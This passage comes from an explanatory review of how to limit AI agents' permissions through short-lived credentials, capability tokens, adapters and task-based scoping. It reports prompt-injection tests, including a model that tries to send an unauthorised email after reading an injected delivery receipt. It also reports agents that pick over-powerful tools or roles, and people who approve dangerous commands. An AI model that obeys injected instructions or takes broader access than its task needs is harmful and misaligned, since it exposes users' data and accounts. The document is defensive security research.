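For these results, Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's specification. They note that none of the three frameworks is presented as an authorization system, so the comparison shows what developers have to add themselves. It gives little indication of how many have done so. They cite an independent audit in which Mellafe Zuvic reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph, and a survey by Zhou and colleagues, who found that over 40 percent of 7,973 live MCP servers offered tools without any authentication.

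They then built a broker that combines capability tokens with an adapter. When one agent hands work to another, the broker issues a new short-lived token that covers only the smaller task and works only for the receiving agent. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks the token without using a model. An agent can't narrow its own token offline, as the holder of a macaroon can.

In their tests, the broker blocked one example of each threat and eleven attacks on its own design, such as removing a restriction or using a token whose parent somebody had revoked. It also rejected all 200,000 forged or altered tokens. The most striking result came from 2,000 random delegations in a simulated company with 8,100 possible combinations of tool and resource:

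| What the compromised sub-agent received | Actions it could reach |
|---|---|
| A copy of the main agent's broad token | 8,100 |
| A token from the broker for its own task | 1.5 on average |

The ratio of 5,400 to 1 follows from how the simulation was set up. The broad token lets its holder reach all 8,100 actions in the simulated company, while the narrow token covers one task, and the tasks averaged 1.5 actions. In a simulated company ten times as large, the ratio would be ten times as high with no change to the broker. Dantuluri and Sundi make much the same point, and instead emphasize that a sub-agent's reach stays the same size as the company grows.

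That property is valuable, but it concerns the number of reachable actions, not the harm they can do. If the sub-agent's task is to make a payment, a single reachable action may be the one the attacker wants. The broker checks the tool and the resource, so it would approve a payment to the wrong person unless the resource identifies the recipient. The broker's success against misuse of authority therefore means that it blocked calls outside the delegated task. AGENTCAP addresses calls within the task by checking their arguments.

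The tests also used no live model and none of the frameworks in the comparison. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells LLM Shield, a product based on the same principles. They have not released the broker's code, so outsiders can't repeat the tests. The results are good evidence that the broker follows its own rules, but they don't show whether a company could write tasks this narrow for real sub-agents.

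### A second email after the lease has ended

Expiry can stop a misled agent if the lease ends before the agent reads the attacker's instruction. Yu and colleagues got most of their step-lease results from scripted replays, but they also tested a live model, the small open model Qwen2 7B. They gave it a simulated mailbox and asked it to read a message, draft a reply, send the approved reply and archive the original. After sending the reply, the agent received a delivery receipt with an injected instruction to send a second email to an outsider.

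The model tried to send the second email in all 12 runs that contained the instruction. What happened next depended only on its permissions:

| Permissions | Second email sent |
|---|---|
| Full access | 3 of 3 |
| Whole task granted at the start | 3 of 3 |
| Grants accumulate | 3 of 3 |
| One lease per step | 0 of 3 |

The email went out in all nine runs where the agent kept its permission to send, and in none of the three where that permission ended with the approved reply. After the refusal, the model then archived the message. It completed the required steps in all 12 runs that had no attack.

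This very small test used one model, one task and one injected instruction. The three repetitions of each setting followed the same sequence of actions, so the nine-against-three split is closer to one repeated observation than to twelve independent ones. The step lease also relied on an oracle, as it did in the replays.

The position of the instruction also matters. It arrived after the approved reply, when a step lease had already removed the permission to send. If it had been in the first message, the agent would have read it before drafting the reply and could have addressed the reply to the outsider. The lease would have allowed this because the simulator checked whether the agent could send email at that step, but not the recipient. The company would need to check the recipient too to stop it.

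## How is the scope of a lease chosen, and what does a wrong choice cost?

A session policy can limit the release agent to one folder, but the issuer first has to know which folder the agent needs. The agent's identity and role don't contain that information, and the user's request may contain only part of it. Surapani and colleagues point out that planning steps, retrieved documents and sub-agents can come between the request and the call that reaches a service.

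If the issuer grants too many permissions, an attacker who steals the credential or injects instructions into the agent can use the extra ones. If it grants too few, the agent fails or has to ask for more. The issuer can make both mistakes on the same task, so making it stricter or looser won't necessarily help. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) and *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) both cite a study in which leading models withheld permissions that tasks needed and granted permissions they didn't need.

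### Four ways to choose

The simplest method is a fixed policy for each role, such as an AWS role policy. Nothing the agent reads can change the policy, but it can be far too broad for a single task. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding agent with an older type of GitHub token, which lets it use about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository its user can access. To summarize the open issues in one repository, the agent needs only two read-only tools.

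Fixed policies can also be too narrow. In *AGENTCAP*, an automatic check of a customer-service policy showed that no agent could ever get permission to delete a customer, because two of the policy's rules conflicted.

A second method computes the permissions from the text of the task before work starts. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes a system that authorizes only the operations a task implies. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, lists other systems that choose scopes by comparing the meaning of the scopes with that of the task. One of them puts the chosen scopes in a macaroon.

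With the third method, the agent starts with little authority and requests more as it works. This suits tasks whose needs become clear only partway through, but an injected instruction can also lead the agent to request more authority.

The fourth method is human approval, either of the initial scope or of each addition. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) argues that natural-language prompts alone are an incomplete way to set limits, and proposes translating a user's instructions into structured permissions that people can review.

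### Six hundred tasks and fifteen permissions

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a design that combines the first two methods. It grants a permission only if three components agree:

- A role ceiling lists what each department may ever do.
- A classifier reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs.
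- A set of rules removes dangerous combinations, such as reading the database and sending web requests, unless the company's policy allows them for that department.

A language model wrote the 600 tasks for an invented company with six departments. Each task has a label listing the minimum permissions it needs, from a set of fifteen. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100.

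The main classifier was RoBERTa-large, a small language model that took about fourteen minutes to train for this job on one graphics processor. Noyan compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5, which received instructions and six examples, and with a simple statistical method based on word frequencies:

| | Word frequencies | RoBERTa-large | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least one needed permission withheld | 43% | 21% | 11% |
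| Tasks with at least one unneeded permission granted | 33% | 23% | 42% |
| Precision (share of grants that were needed, averaged over the permissions) | 0.765 | 0.897 | 0.842 |

RoBERTa would have left about one task in five without a permission it needed. Haiku did this half as often but granted unneeded permissions to almost twice as many tasks. Noyan prefers RoBERTa as a security gate because an attacker can't use a permission that was withheld. A company that needs its agents to finish their work might choose Haiku.

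Before the experiments, Noyan decided that a classifier fit for practical use should withhold needed permissions from fewer than 10 percent of tasks and have a precision of at least 0.90. No setting of either model met both conditions. RoBERTa's strictest setting reached a precision of 0.941 but withheld needed permissions from 27 percent of tasks. Haiku's loosest setting reduced that share to 10 percent, but its precision fell to 0.697.

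In Noyan's main result, the full design removed 84.4 percent of the authority that an agent with all fifteen permissions would have, counting riskier permissions more heavily. Role ceilings alone removed 27.9 percent. The score also rises when a system removes permissions that a task needs, so a system that granted nothing would score 100 percent. Adding the role ceilings to the classifier raised the score from 84.2 to 84.4 percent only because it removed two permissions that tasks needed. Noyan's figures imply that granting exactly the right permissions would have removed at most about 86 percent, so the classifier left little unneeded authority in place. Its larger problem was withholding permissions that tasks needed.

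The combination rules removed nothing further when the classifier was working. Without the classifier, they reduced the authority of three departments by 11.5 to 13.6 percent but blocked 6 to 31 percent of those departments' legitimate tasks. The worst case was data analysis, where 28 of 90 tasks needed to send web requests. None of the 28 needed to read uploaded files, but the department's role allowed both, so a rule removed web access. Noyan suggests applying such rules only when an agent tries to use both permissions, but did not test this.

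Some of the errors came from how the permissions were defined. Permission to read the database accounted for a quarter of all unneeded grants, and it covers both harmless and sensitive records. Noyan recommends splitting it, because even a better classifier cannot grant access to only the harmless records while a single permission covers both.

No agent carried out any of the tasks, so the results show how well the predictions matched the labels, not how much work agents would have finished. All the tasks were legitimate, and none contained text written to mislead the classifier. The training and test tasks came from the same six departments, so the classifier may have learned what each department usually needs and might do worse on tasks from a new one.

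### The cost of a scope that is too narrow

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) combines the second and third methods. In its example, a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in an email from Alice. A model writes an initial policy that allows the agent only to search for that email. The email asks the agent to post a summary of recent messages to Slack, so the model proposes adding permission to read email and post to Slack.

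A solver, a program that answers logical questions exactly, compares the new policy with the old one. If the new policy allows no additional calls, it takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval from a person or an automatic rule. In tests on AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark, only 6 percent of updates needed approval.

AGENTCAP's developers compared Progent with their own system on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o for both:

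| Tasks completed | Progent | AGENTCAP |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 68.04% | 78.35% |
| Under attack | 59.64% | 74.88% |

Without an attack, the agent completed 66 of 97 tasks (68 percent) with Progent, 76 (78 percent) with AGENTCAP and 79 (81 percent) with no defense. Under attack, the agent with no defense completed 73.61 percent, so Progent's restrictions reduced task completion more than the attacks did.

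AGENTCAP's developers attribute the difference to the way Progent's policies limit arguments. The model often allows only values it can anticipate from the task, so the policy blocks legitimate calls with other values. If a user asks an agent to write to everyone who missed a meeting, a policy that lists the expected addresses before the agent has seen the attendance record will probably leave some out. AGENTCAP instead accepts any address that appears in a source its policy marks as trusted.

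This explanation is plausible, but the developers did not test it separately, and they ran each system only once. The comparison was also uneven, because people wrote AGENTCAP's policies after reading the benchmark's tasks, while Progent's model wrote a policy for each task as it came. In Shi and colleagues' tests, which always allowed common read-only tools and approved every expansion, Progent kept task completion high and reduced successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. The loss of about ten percentage points against AGENTCAP may therefore depend partly on Progent's settings.

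### Why agents reach for too much

An agent that requests its own permissions may ask for more than it needs. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), Yang, Bu and colleagues found that 6 of 11 models chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30 percent of cases. Parkinson and colleagues cite this finding in their proposal to charge agents for authority.

The ToolPrivBench benchmark has 544 simulated scenarios. Each offers three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, any of which can complete the task. The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The researchers counted how often a model used a powerful tool before it had tried all the ordinary ones. The rates ranged from under 10 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 to 64.9 percent for the small model Qwen3-8B.

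Errors made the problem much worse. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios, but it chose one in 13 after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. If S3 were briefly unavailable, the release agent might request access to the whole bucket when it only needed to retry. The PocketOS agent also ran into a credential problem before it looked for another token.

An October 2026 follow-up tested whether agents choose differently when they can see how powerful each tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models. They added a label to each tool with its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10, but charged nothing and blocked nothing. In some runs they also told the model to use the least powerful tool and to retry after an error. Qwen3.5-397B,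 the model with the largest gain, did as follows:

| What the model received | Used a powerful tool too early | Finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 51.1% |

The labels alone mostly delayed the use of a powerful tool. The model tried all three ordinary tools, got an error from each, and then used a powerful one, although a second call to any ordinary tool would have worked. Labels therefore influence models, but they don't replace enforced limits. Even with the best combination of labels and instruction for each model, five of the eight models finished fewer than a third of the scenarios without using a powerful tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used powerful tools, but with neither labels nor the instruction it completed only 19.9 percent of the scenarios, because it usually stopped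 and reported the errors.

*FORTIS* (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, without telling them which options were more powerful, and *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* describes the amount of unneeded privilege as substantial. These models are no longer the newest. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a cloud role with full control of the account. An automatic check stopped it.

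### What people approve

Human approval is meant to catch such requests, but people approve nearly all of them. Parkinson and colleagues cite an approval rate of 93 percent from *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's March 2026 post about its coding agent. By August, Anthropic was reporting 97 percent.

Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

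Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default, and the testers might have taken more care with their own projects. But the decline during a session fits the concern that people stop reading frequent prompts. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Progent also stopped every attack in its AgentDojo tests when a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion. Human approval therefore seems to work better when people review a few meaningful decisions.

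### Whether a model may help to choose

A model that chooses permissions has to read the text of the task, which an attacker may have influenced. Researchers disagree about how far to trust the model's choice.

Noyan treats the classifier as a trusted component but acknowledges that it would grant too much if someone manipulated the task description. However, the classifier decides before the agent starts, so an agent that goes wrong later can't influence the decision. Noyan also argues that the classifier doesn't have to become more capable as agents do, because it judges only the request.

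Shi and colleagues assume that the user's request is honest and that attacks arrive later, in the material the agent reads. In their tests, the initial policy alone reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 2.5 percent. Later policy updates, however, depend on untrusted text. The solver detects every attempt to expand the policy but can't determine whether the task needs the expansion, so protection depends on who approves it.

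Parkinson and colleagues trust neither the task text nor any model that gives advice about permissions. In their design, a model may recommend a scope, but the owner and the organization set outer limits that apply regardless. The question does not arise in AGENTCAP, because people write its policies.

It is reasonable to assume that a request is honest when a user types it directly, but riskier when the task comes from a support ticket or another agent. Even a user's own request may leave out details, and *Beyond OAuth* suggests that the agent fill them in before it submits the task for authorization. If the agent takes a missing detail from an email, the sender may have influenced the text that determines the scope.

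A company can limit this risk by letting the model narrow a fixed policy but not widen it, as an AWS session policy narrows a role. A misled model can then grant at most what the fixed policy allows. That may still be a lot, since Noyan's role ceilings left about 72 percent of the weighted authority in place. An attacker could also trick the model into withholding a permission the task needs, which would stop the work but expose nothing. A task that turns out to need more than the fixed policy allows is harder to handle, because somebody has to decide whether to widen the policy.

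Trusted software can set the release agent's scope without using a model. The build system that starts the agent already has the build number, so the software can insert "512" into a policy template that an administrator wrote in advance. A general-purpose assistant is harder to limit this way because nobody can write a template for every request it might receive.

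## How do the three mechanisms compare in speed, trust and coverage?

Once the build system has supplied the number 512, the company can write that limit into an AWS session policy, a macaroon or an adapter's rules. The choice determines which software checks the limit and what an attacker has to break into to get around it:

| Mechanism | Who enforces the limit | Finest limit | Support needed from the target | Delegation | If the issuer is down | What the company must trust |
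|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issued token | The target system | Whatever the target's permissions can express, such as one file | Temporary credentials with narrow permissions | A narrower token requires another request to the issuer | The token works until it expires | The issuer and the target's own checks |
| Capability token | Any service that verifies the token | Any condition the verifier can check, including a single argument | A verifier, in the target or in front of it | The holder of a macaroon or Biscuit can narrow it offline | Tokens work until they expire, and holders can still narrow them | The signing key and every verifier |
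| Adapter-enforced role | The adapter | Any value in the request, and the number of earlier requests | Only a credential that the adapter can use | The adapter needs a role for each sub-agent | Calls continue while the adapter's own credential is valid | The adapter, and the absence of other routes to the target |

How fine a limit can be depends on the software that checks it, not on the format of the credential. A macaroon can contain the caveat "port = 443", but the company would need its own verifier to check the port in each AWS request against it. Limits on totals also need a shared record. *AIP* (2026), a protocol that can carry Biscuits in calls to MCP tools, treats the budget in a token as a ceiling for that token and leaves the running total to other software.

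An adapter can cover the most services because it requires the least from them. Delegation is harder, since an agent can't pass on a credential it doesn't hold. The company has to either define a role for each sub-agent or let the adapter accept a capability token as evidence of what the sub-agent may do.

Surapani and colleagues compare six places where software can check an agent's call and find a trade-off. A check close to the model can take the task into account, but the agent may be able to bypass it. A check at the target is hard to bypass, but often has little information beyond who holds the credential. An adapter sits between the two and depends on the host program for information about the task.

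### When the issuer is down

Short leases make agents depend on the issuer, which can have problems for more than an hour at a time. During a large AWS outage on October 19 and 20, 2025, AWS's token service, STS, had errors and delays in the Northern Virginia region from 11:51 PM to 1:19 AM and again from 8:31 to 9:59 AM, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

Each period lasted 88 minutes. A fifteen-minute credential issued just before either period would have expired with more than an hour left, while a two-hour credential would have lasted throughout. AWS describes errors and delays rather than a complete stop, so some agents might have got a new credential by retrying.

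Expired credentials also caused trouble inside AWS, where some machines in Redshift, Amazon's data warehouse service, could not refresh theirs. Redshift's automation tried to replace the machines, but AWS could not start new ones then. Some customers' databases stayed unavailable long after STS had recovered, and AWS finished restoring them at 4:05 AM on October 21, about 28 hours after the first STS errors.

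Capability tokens work better during an outage if the agent already has one. The release agent could still narrow its macaroon and pass it on, and the log service could still verify it. AGENTCAP lacks this advantage because its policy engine issues a token for every call, so an agent would have to stop at its next call if the engine failed.

An adapter that already has a working chat credential doesn't need an issuer, but it is itself a point of failure. The *Sovereign Execution Broker* depends on its own database and revocation service as well as on AWS, so its developers ran three copies of the broker. They acknowledge that keeping such a system available requires substantial additional infrastructure.

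### What the measured times include

Published times range from less than a tenth of a millisecond to more than a tenth of a second, mainly because they cover different work. Two further prototypes have times in the middle of this range. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) measures a proxy that verifies an agent's certificate and logs each call. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) uses 10,000 simulated records to measure a control layer that compares an agent's proposed action with a policy.

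| System | What the time includes | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTCAP | Issuing a token | 0.067 ms |
| AGENTCAP | Verifying a token | 0.080 ms |
| AGENTCAP | Handling a three-level delegation chain | 0.151 ms |
| *AIP* | Verifying a Biscuit after five delegations | 0.45 ms in Python, 0.75 ms in Rust |
| *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* | Checking a call and logging it | 0.62 ms |
| *Sovereign Agentic Loops* | Fetching context, deciding and recording the decision | 12.4 ms |
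| *Sovereign Execution Broker* on Kubernetes | All the broker's work for one change | 28.2 ms |
| *Sovereign Execution Broker* on AWS | All the broker's work for one change | 136.9 ms |

AGENTCAP takes 66.9 microseconds to issue a token and 79.9 to verify one, times too short to include an ordinary trip across a network. In the broker's test setup, the average network delay between the broker and its database was 1.1 milliseconds, about seven times as long as AGENTCAP's issuance and verification together. If a company ran AGENTCAP's policy engine on a separate machine, the network would probably take longer than the cryptography.

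The broker takes far longer because it contacts other services for every change:

| Part of the broker's work | Kubernetes | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying the signed approval and matching the request | 0.25 ms | 0.28 ms |
| Reserving the single-use number | 3.20 ms | 3.20 ms |
| Reading the target's current state | 12.10 ms | 85.30 ms |
| Creating the credential | 12.10 ms | 46.70 ms |
| Recording the outcome | 0.55 ms | 1.42 ms |
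| **Total** | **28.20 ms** | **136.90 ms** |

(The paper's text gives 105.2 milliseconds for creating an AWS credential and 195 for the total. Its tables agree with one another on the lower figures used here.)

Reading the current state and creating a credential take up 86 percent of the broker's time on Kubernetes and 96 percent on AWS. The broker's closest equivalent to AGENTCAP's verification takes about a quarter of a millisecond, so the two systems' cryptography differs much less in speed than their total times suggest.

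Both steps are optional for an adapter. Without the state check, the broker would add 51.6 milliseconds on AWS. A simpler proxy that only compared requests with a fixed policy added about 8 milliseconds, which is probably closer to what the release agent's chat adapter would add. The state check can also block harmless requests. When the developers allowed no change between approval and execution, the broker rejected 4.2 percent of requests in a simulated workload.

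These delays will rarely slow an agent noticeably. Tallam estimates that an agent's action usually takes between 100 milliseconds and several seconds, mostly because of the model and the tool. In *AIP*'s test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, an exchange in which one agent handed a task to another took 2.75 seconds on average. Creating, delegating and verifying the token took 2.4 milliseconds of that, or 0.09 percent. Even the broker's 136.9 milliseconds would have added about 5 percent.

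The number of requests per second is a more serious limit. On Kubernetes, the broker handled up to 820 requests a second, with its database as the bottleneck. On AWS it handled only 240, because STS began to reject requests for new credentials. If each agent took two actions a second and needed a new credential for each action, 120 agents would use all of the AWS capacity.

According to AWS, the default quota for such requests is 600 a second for each account and region. Several operations share this quota, and customers can request an increase. The broker's developers do not explain why throttling began at less than half of the default. Other software in the same account may have used part of the quota, so a company should measure its own limit before planning to issue a credential for every action.

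### One token for many actions, or one for each

To avoid throttling, AWS advises customers to store credentials for reuse and to consider longer sessions. This is sensible for ordinary software, but it means a stolen credential works for longer and usually gives the thief access to more. The time saved by longer sessions can also be small. In *MAGIQ* (2026), a security design for groups of agents, a coordinating agent that works with fifteen others spends about 175 seconds a day (0.2 percent of the day) setting up connections if each lasts one minute, and less than 3 seconds if each lasts an hour.

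Suppose a program that an agent has started needs to read 1,000 log files in S3, at two a second. The reading takes 500 seconds. The company could issue one credential for the folder, one for every 20 files or one for each file. Twenty is roughly the most that a session policy can list. Using the broker's median of 46.7 milliseconds for each credential gives:

| Arrangement | Credentials issued | Time spent issuing them | Files that one stolen credential exposes |
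|---|---|---|---|
| One for the folder | 1 | 0.05 seconds | All 1,000, and any others in the folder |
| One for every 20 files | 50 | 2.3 seconds | 20 |
| One for each file | 1,000 | 46.7 seconds | 1 |

The middle arrangement looks best here. It adds less than half a percent to the running time and cuts what one stolen credential exposes by 98 percent. A separate credential for each file would add about 9 percent. The actual increases would be somewhat larger in both cases, because a few requests to STS take much longer than the median.

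The last column can be misleading, however, because AWS credentials last at least fifteen minutes and the whole job takes about nine, so the first credential would still work when the last one was issued. If the program kept all 1,000 in memory, a thief who copied that memory could read every file. Issuing a credential for each action therefore helps only if the program discards each one after use, or if an adapter keeps the credentials out of the agent's reach.

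If a service accepted AGENTCAP's tokens, the policy engine could issue 1,000 and the gateway could verify them in about 0.15 seconds of computing time. A network trip for each token would add roughly another second in total. Issuing a token for every action is therefore practical when the company runs its own issuer, but much less so when every token has to come from a cloud provider.

Google Cloud's *Create a downscoped short-lived credential* describes a compromise that works for Google's storage service but not its other services. A broker collects cryptographic material from Google and can then create narrow tokens by itself for a set time, such as an hour. Each token can be limited to files whose names begin with a given prefix. The broker does not have to contact Google for every token, but it has to be well protected because it can create a token for anything in storage that the underlying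 account can reach.

### Many secrets in one place

An adapter or issuer keeps secrets out of many agents, but this can make it a more valuable target than any one of them. Whether the company is more secure overall depends on which secrets the agents held before.

Take fifty agents, each with a 1 percent chance of leaking its credential in a year, and assume that the leaks are independent. If all fifty share one chat credential, the chance that it leaks is:

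1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39 percent

Moving that credential into an adapter reduces the risk as long as the adapter's own chance of a leak is below 39 percent, which should be easy to achieve. If each agent instead has a separate credential that works for only one channel, leaks would expose an average of half a channel a year (50 × 0.01). An adapter that holds all fifty credentials would expose fifty channels at once, so it does better on average only if its chance of a leak is below 1 percent, meaning it must be more secure than a single agent. That is a reasonable goal because an adapter doesn't have to run code or follow text from strangers, but the company would still have to work to reach it.

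The LiteLLM gateway shows how attractive such a target is. Attackers compromised its software packages in March 2026, and they also tried to exploit a flaw in the code that checked callers' keys. ThaiCERT's *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM* (2026) reports that an attacker without a valid key could enter database commands in place of the key. Attackers were trying this within about 36 hours of the flaw's publication, looking for the tables that held keys and provider credentials. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-42208 (GCVE-0-2026-42208)* (2026) warns that an attacker might also be able to change the database. If an adapter kept its roles in the same database, an attacker could then widen a role without stealing anything.

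A third attack, in October, began with a standing credential. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) describes how LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The company noticed in May and removed the file, but did not revoke the key. Five months later, an attacker used the key to get a token that controlled all of LiteLLM's GitHub repositories, then distributed a version of the software that stole users' credentials. The security firm Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads.

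A lease on the master key would have stopped this route if the lease had expired at any time in those five months. Short leases might also have protected some users. The attacker was trying stolen AWS credentials about four and a half hours after publishing the malicious version, by which time many fifteen-minute credentials would have expired. But malware still running on a user's machine could have stolen fresh ones.

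Capability tokens also concentrate trust in the key that signs them. A company that uses AWS credentials already has to trust AWS, but a gateway that can request credentials for every department is a new target for attackers, even if it stores no AWS key.

### One release from start to finish

The release agent can use all three mechanisms together. At 14:00, build 512 is ready:

1. The build system starts the release agent. The agent's host program presents its pod token to the log service and gets a macaroon for the build-log folder, valid until 14:10.
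2. The host program adds caveats that allow only reading, only build 512 and only until 14:05. It gives this narrower macaroon to the sub-agent's host program without contacting any other service.
3. The log service requests a fifteen-minute AWS credential for the build-log folder and keeps it.
4. The sub-agent asks for about thirty log files. The log service verifies the macaroon each time, then fetches the file from S3 with its AWS credential.
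5. The sub-agent returns the test result and the number of failures to the release agent.
6. The release agent calls `post_release_status`. The chat adapter checks the request against the agent's role, attaches the chat credential and posts the message to the release channel.

The log service is also an adapter, because S3 does not accept macaroons. It can safely reuse one AWS credential for all thirty files, since neither agent receives the credential and the macaroon still limits each read to build 512. Reuse takes about 47 milliseconds in total, compared with 1.4 seconds for thirty separate credentials.

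Together, the checks should take roughly a tenth of a second, including 47 milliseconds for the AWS credential, about 12 for the chat adapter and about 1 for each extra network trip. These figures come from different prototypes, so the real total could easily be twice as high, but that would still be shorter than a typical call to a language model.

Suppose an error message in the logs contains an instruction to find a password and post it to the whole company. The macaroon limits the sub-agent's search to build 512, and the chat adapter won't send anything the sub-agent finds there. A password could still leak if either agent had another tool that sends data, such as a web browser.

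The chat adapter offers the weakest protection. If a bug in the log service lets through a request for the payroll folder, AWS will still refuse it because the credential covers only build logs. The chat service has no similar check on the adapter unless the company sets up a separate app for releases. The adapter's credential may also last for months, and anyone who stole it could post without going through the adapter.

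A misled agent can still post a false result. The adapter could prevent this by taking the result directly from the build system, but the agent would then contribute almost nothing to the message, and an ordinary script could post it with less risk.

### Where each one fits

An issued token suits a target that can enforce the whole limit itself, especially if the agent makes many calls. After the first request to the issuer, the agent can call S3 directly with no further delay, and the company maintains little code of its own. An issued token is less suitable if an attacker may be able to read the agent's memory and the target accepts a copied token from anyone.

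Capability tokens are worth using when agents often hand work to one another and the company controls the services that receive the tokens. They are particularly useful between machines or organizations that can't rely on a shared issuer being available. For one agent that calls one service, a session policy does nearly the same job and doesn't require the company to add a verifier or protect a new signing key.

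Some targets require an adapter because their own permissions are too coarse. An adapter is also the safest option for payments, deletions and other actions that are hard to undo, because it checks the exact arguments and the extra tenth of a second hardly matters. *Sovereign Execution Broker* recommends this design for infrequent, high-risk changes such as new firewall rules, and advises against it for automatic controls that must react within microseconds. It also warns that moving an existing company to this design is complex, because the company has to find and close every other route by which an agent could make the same change.
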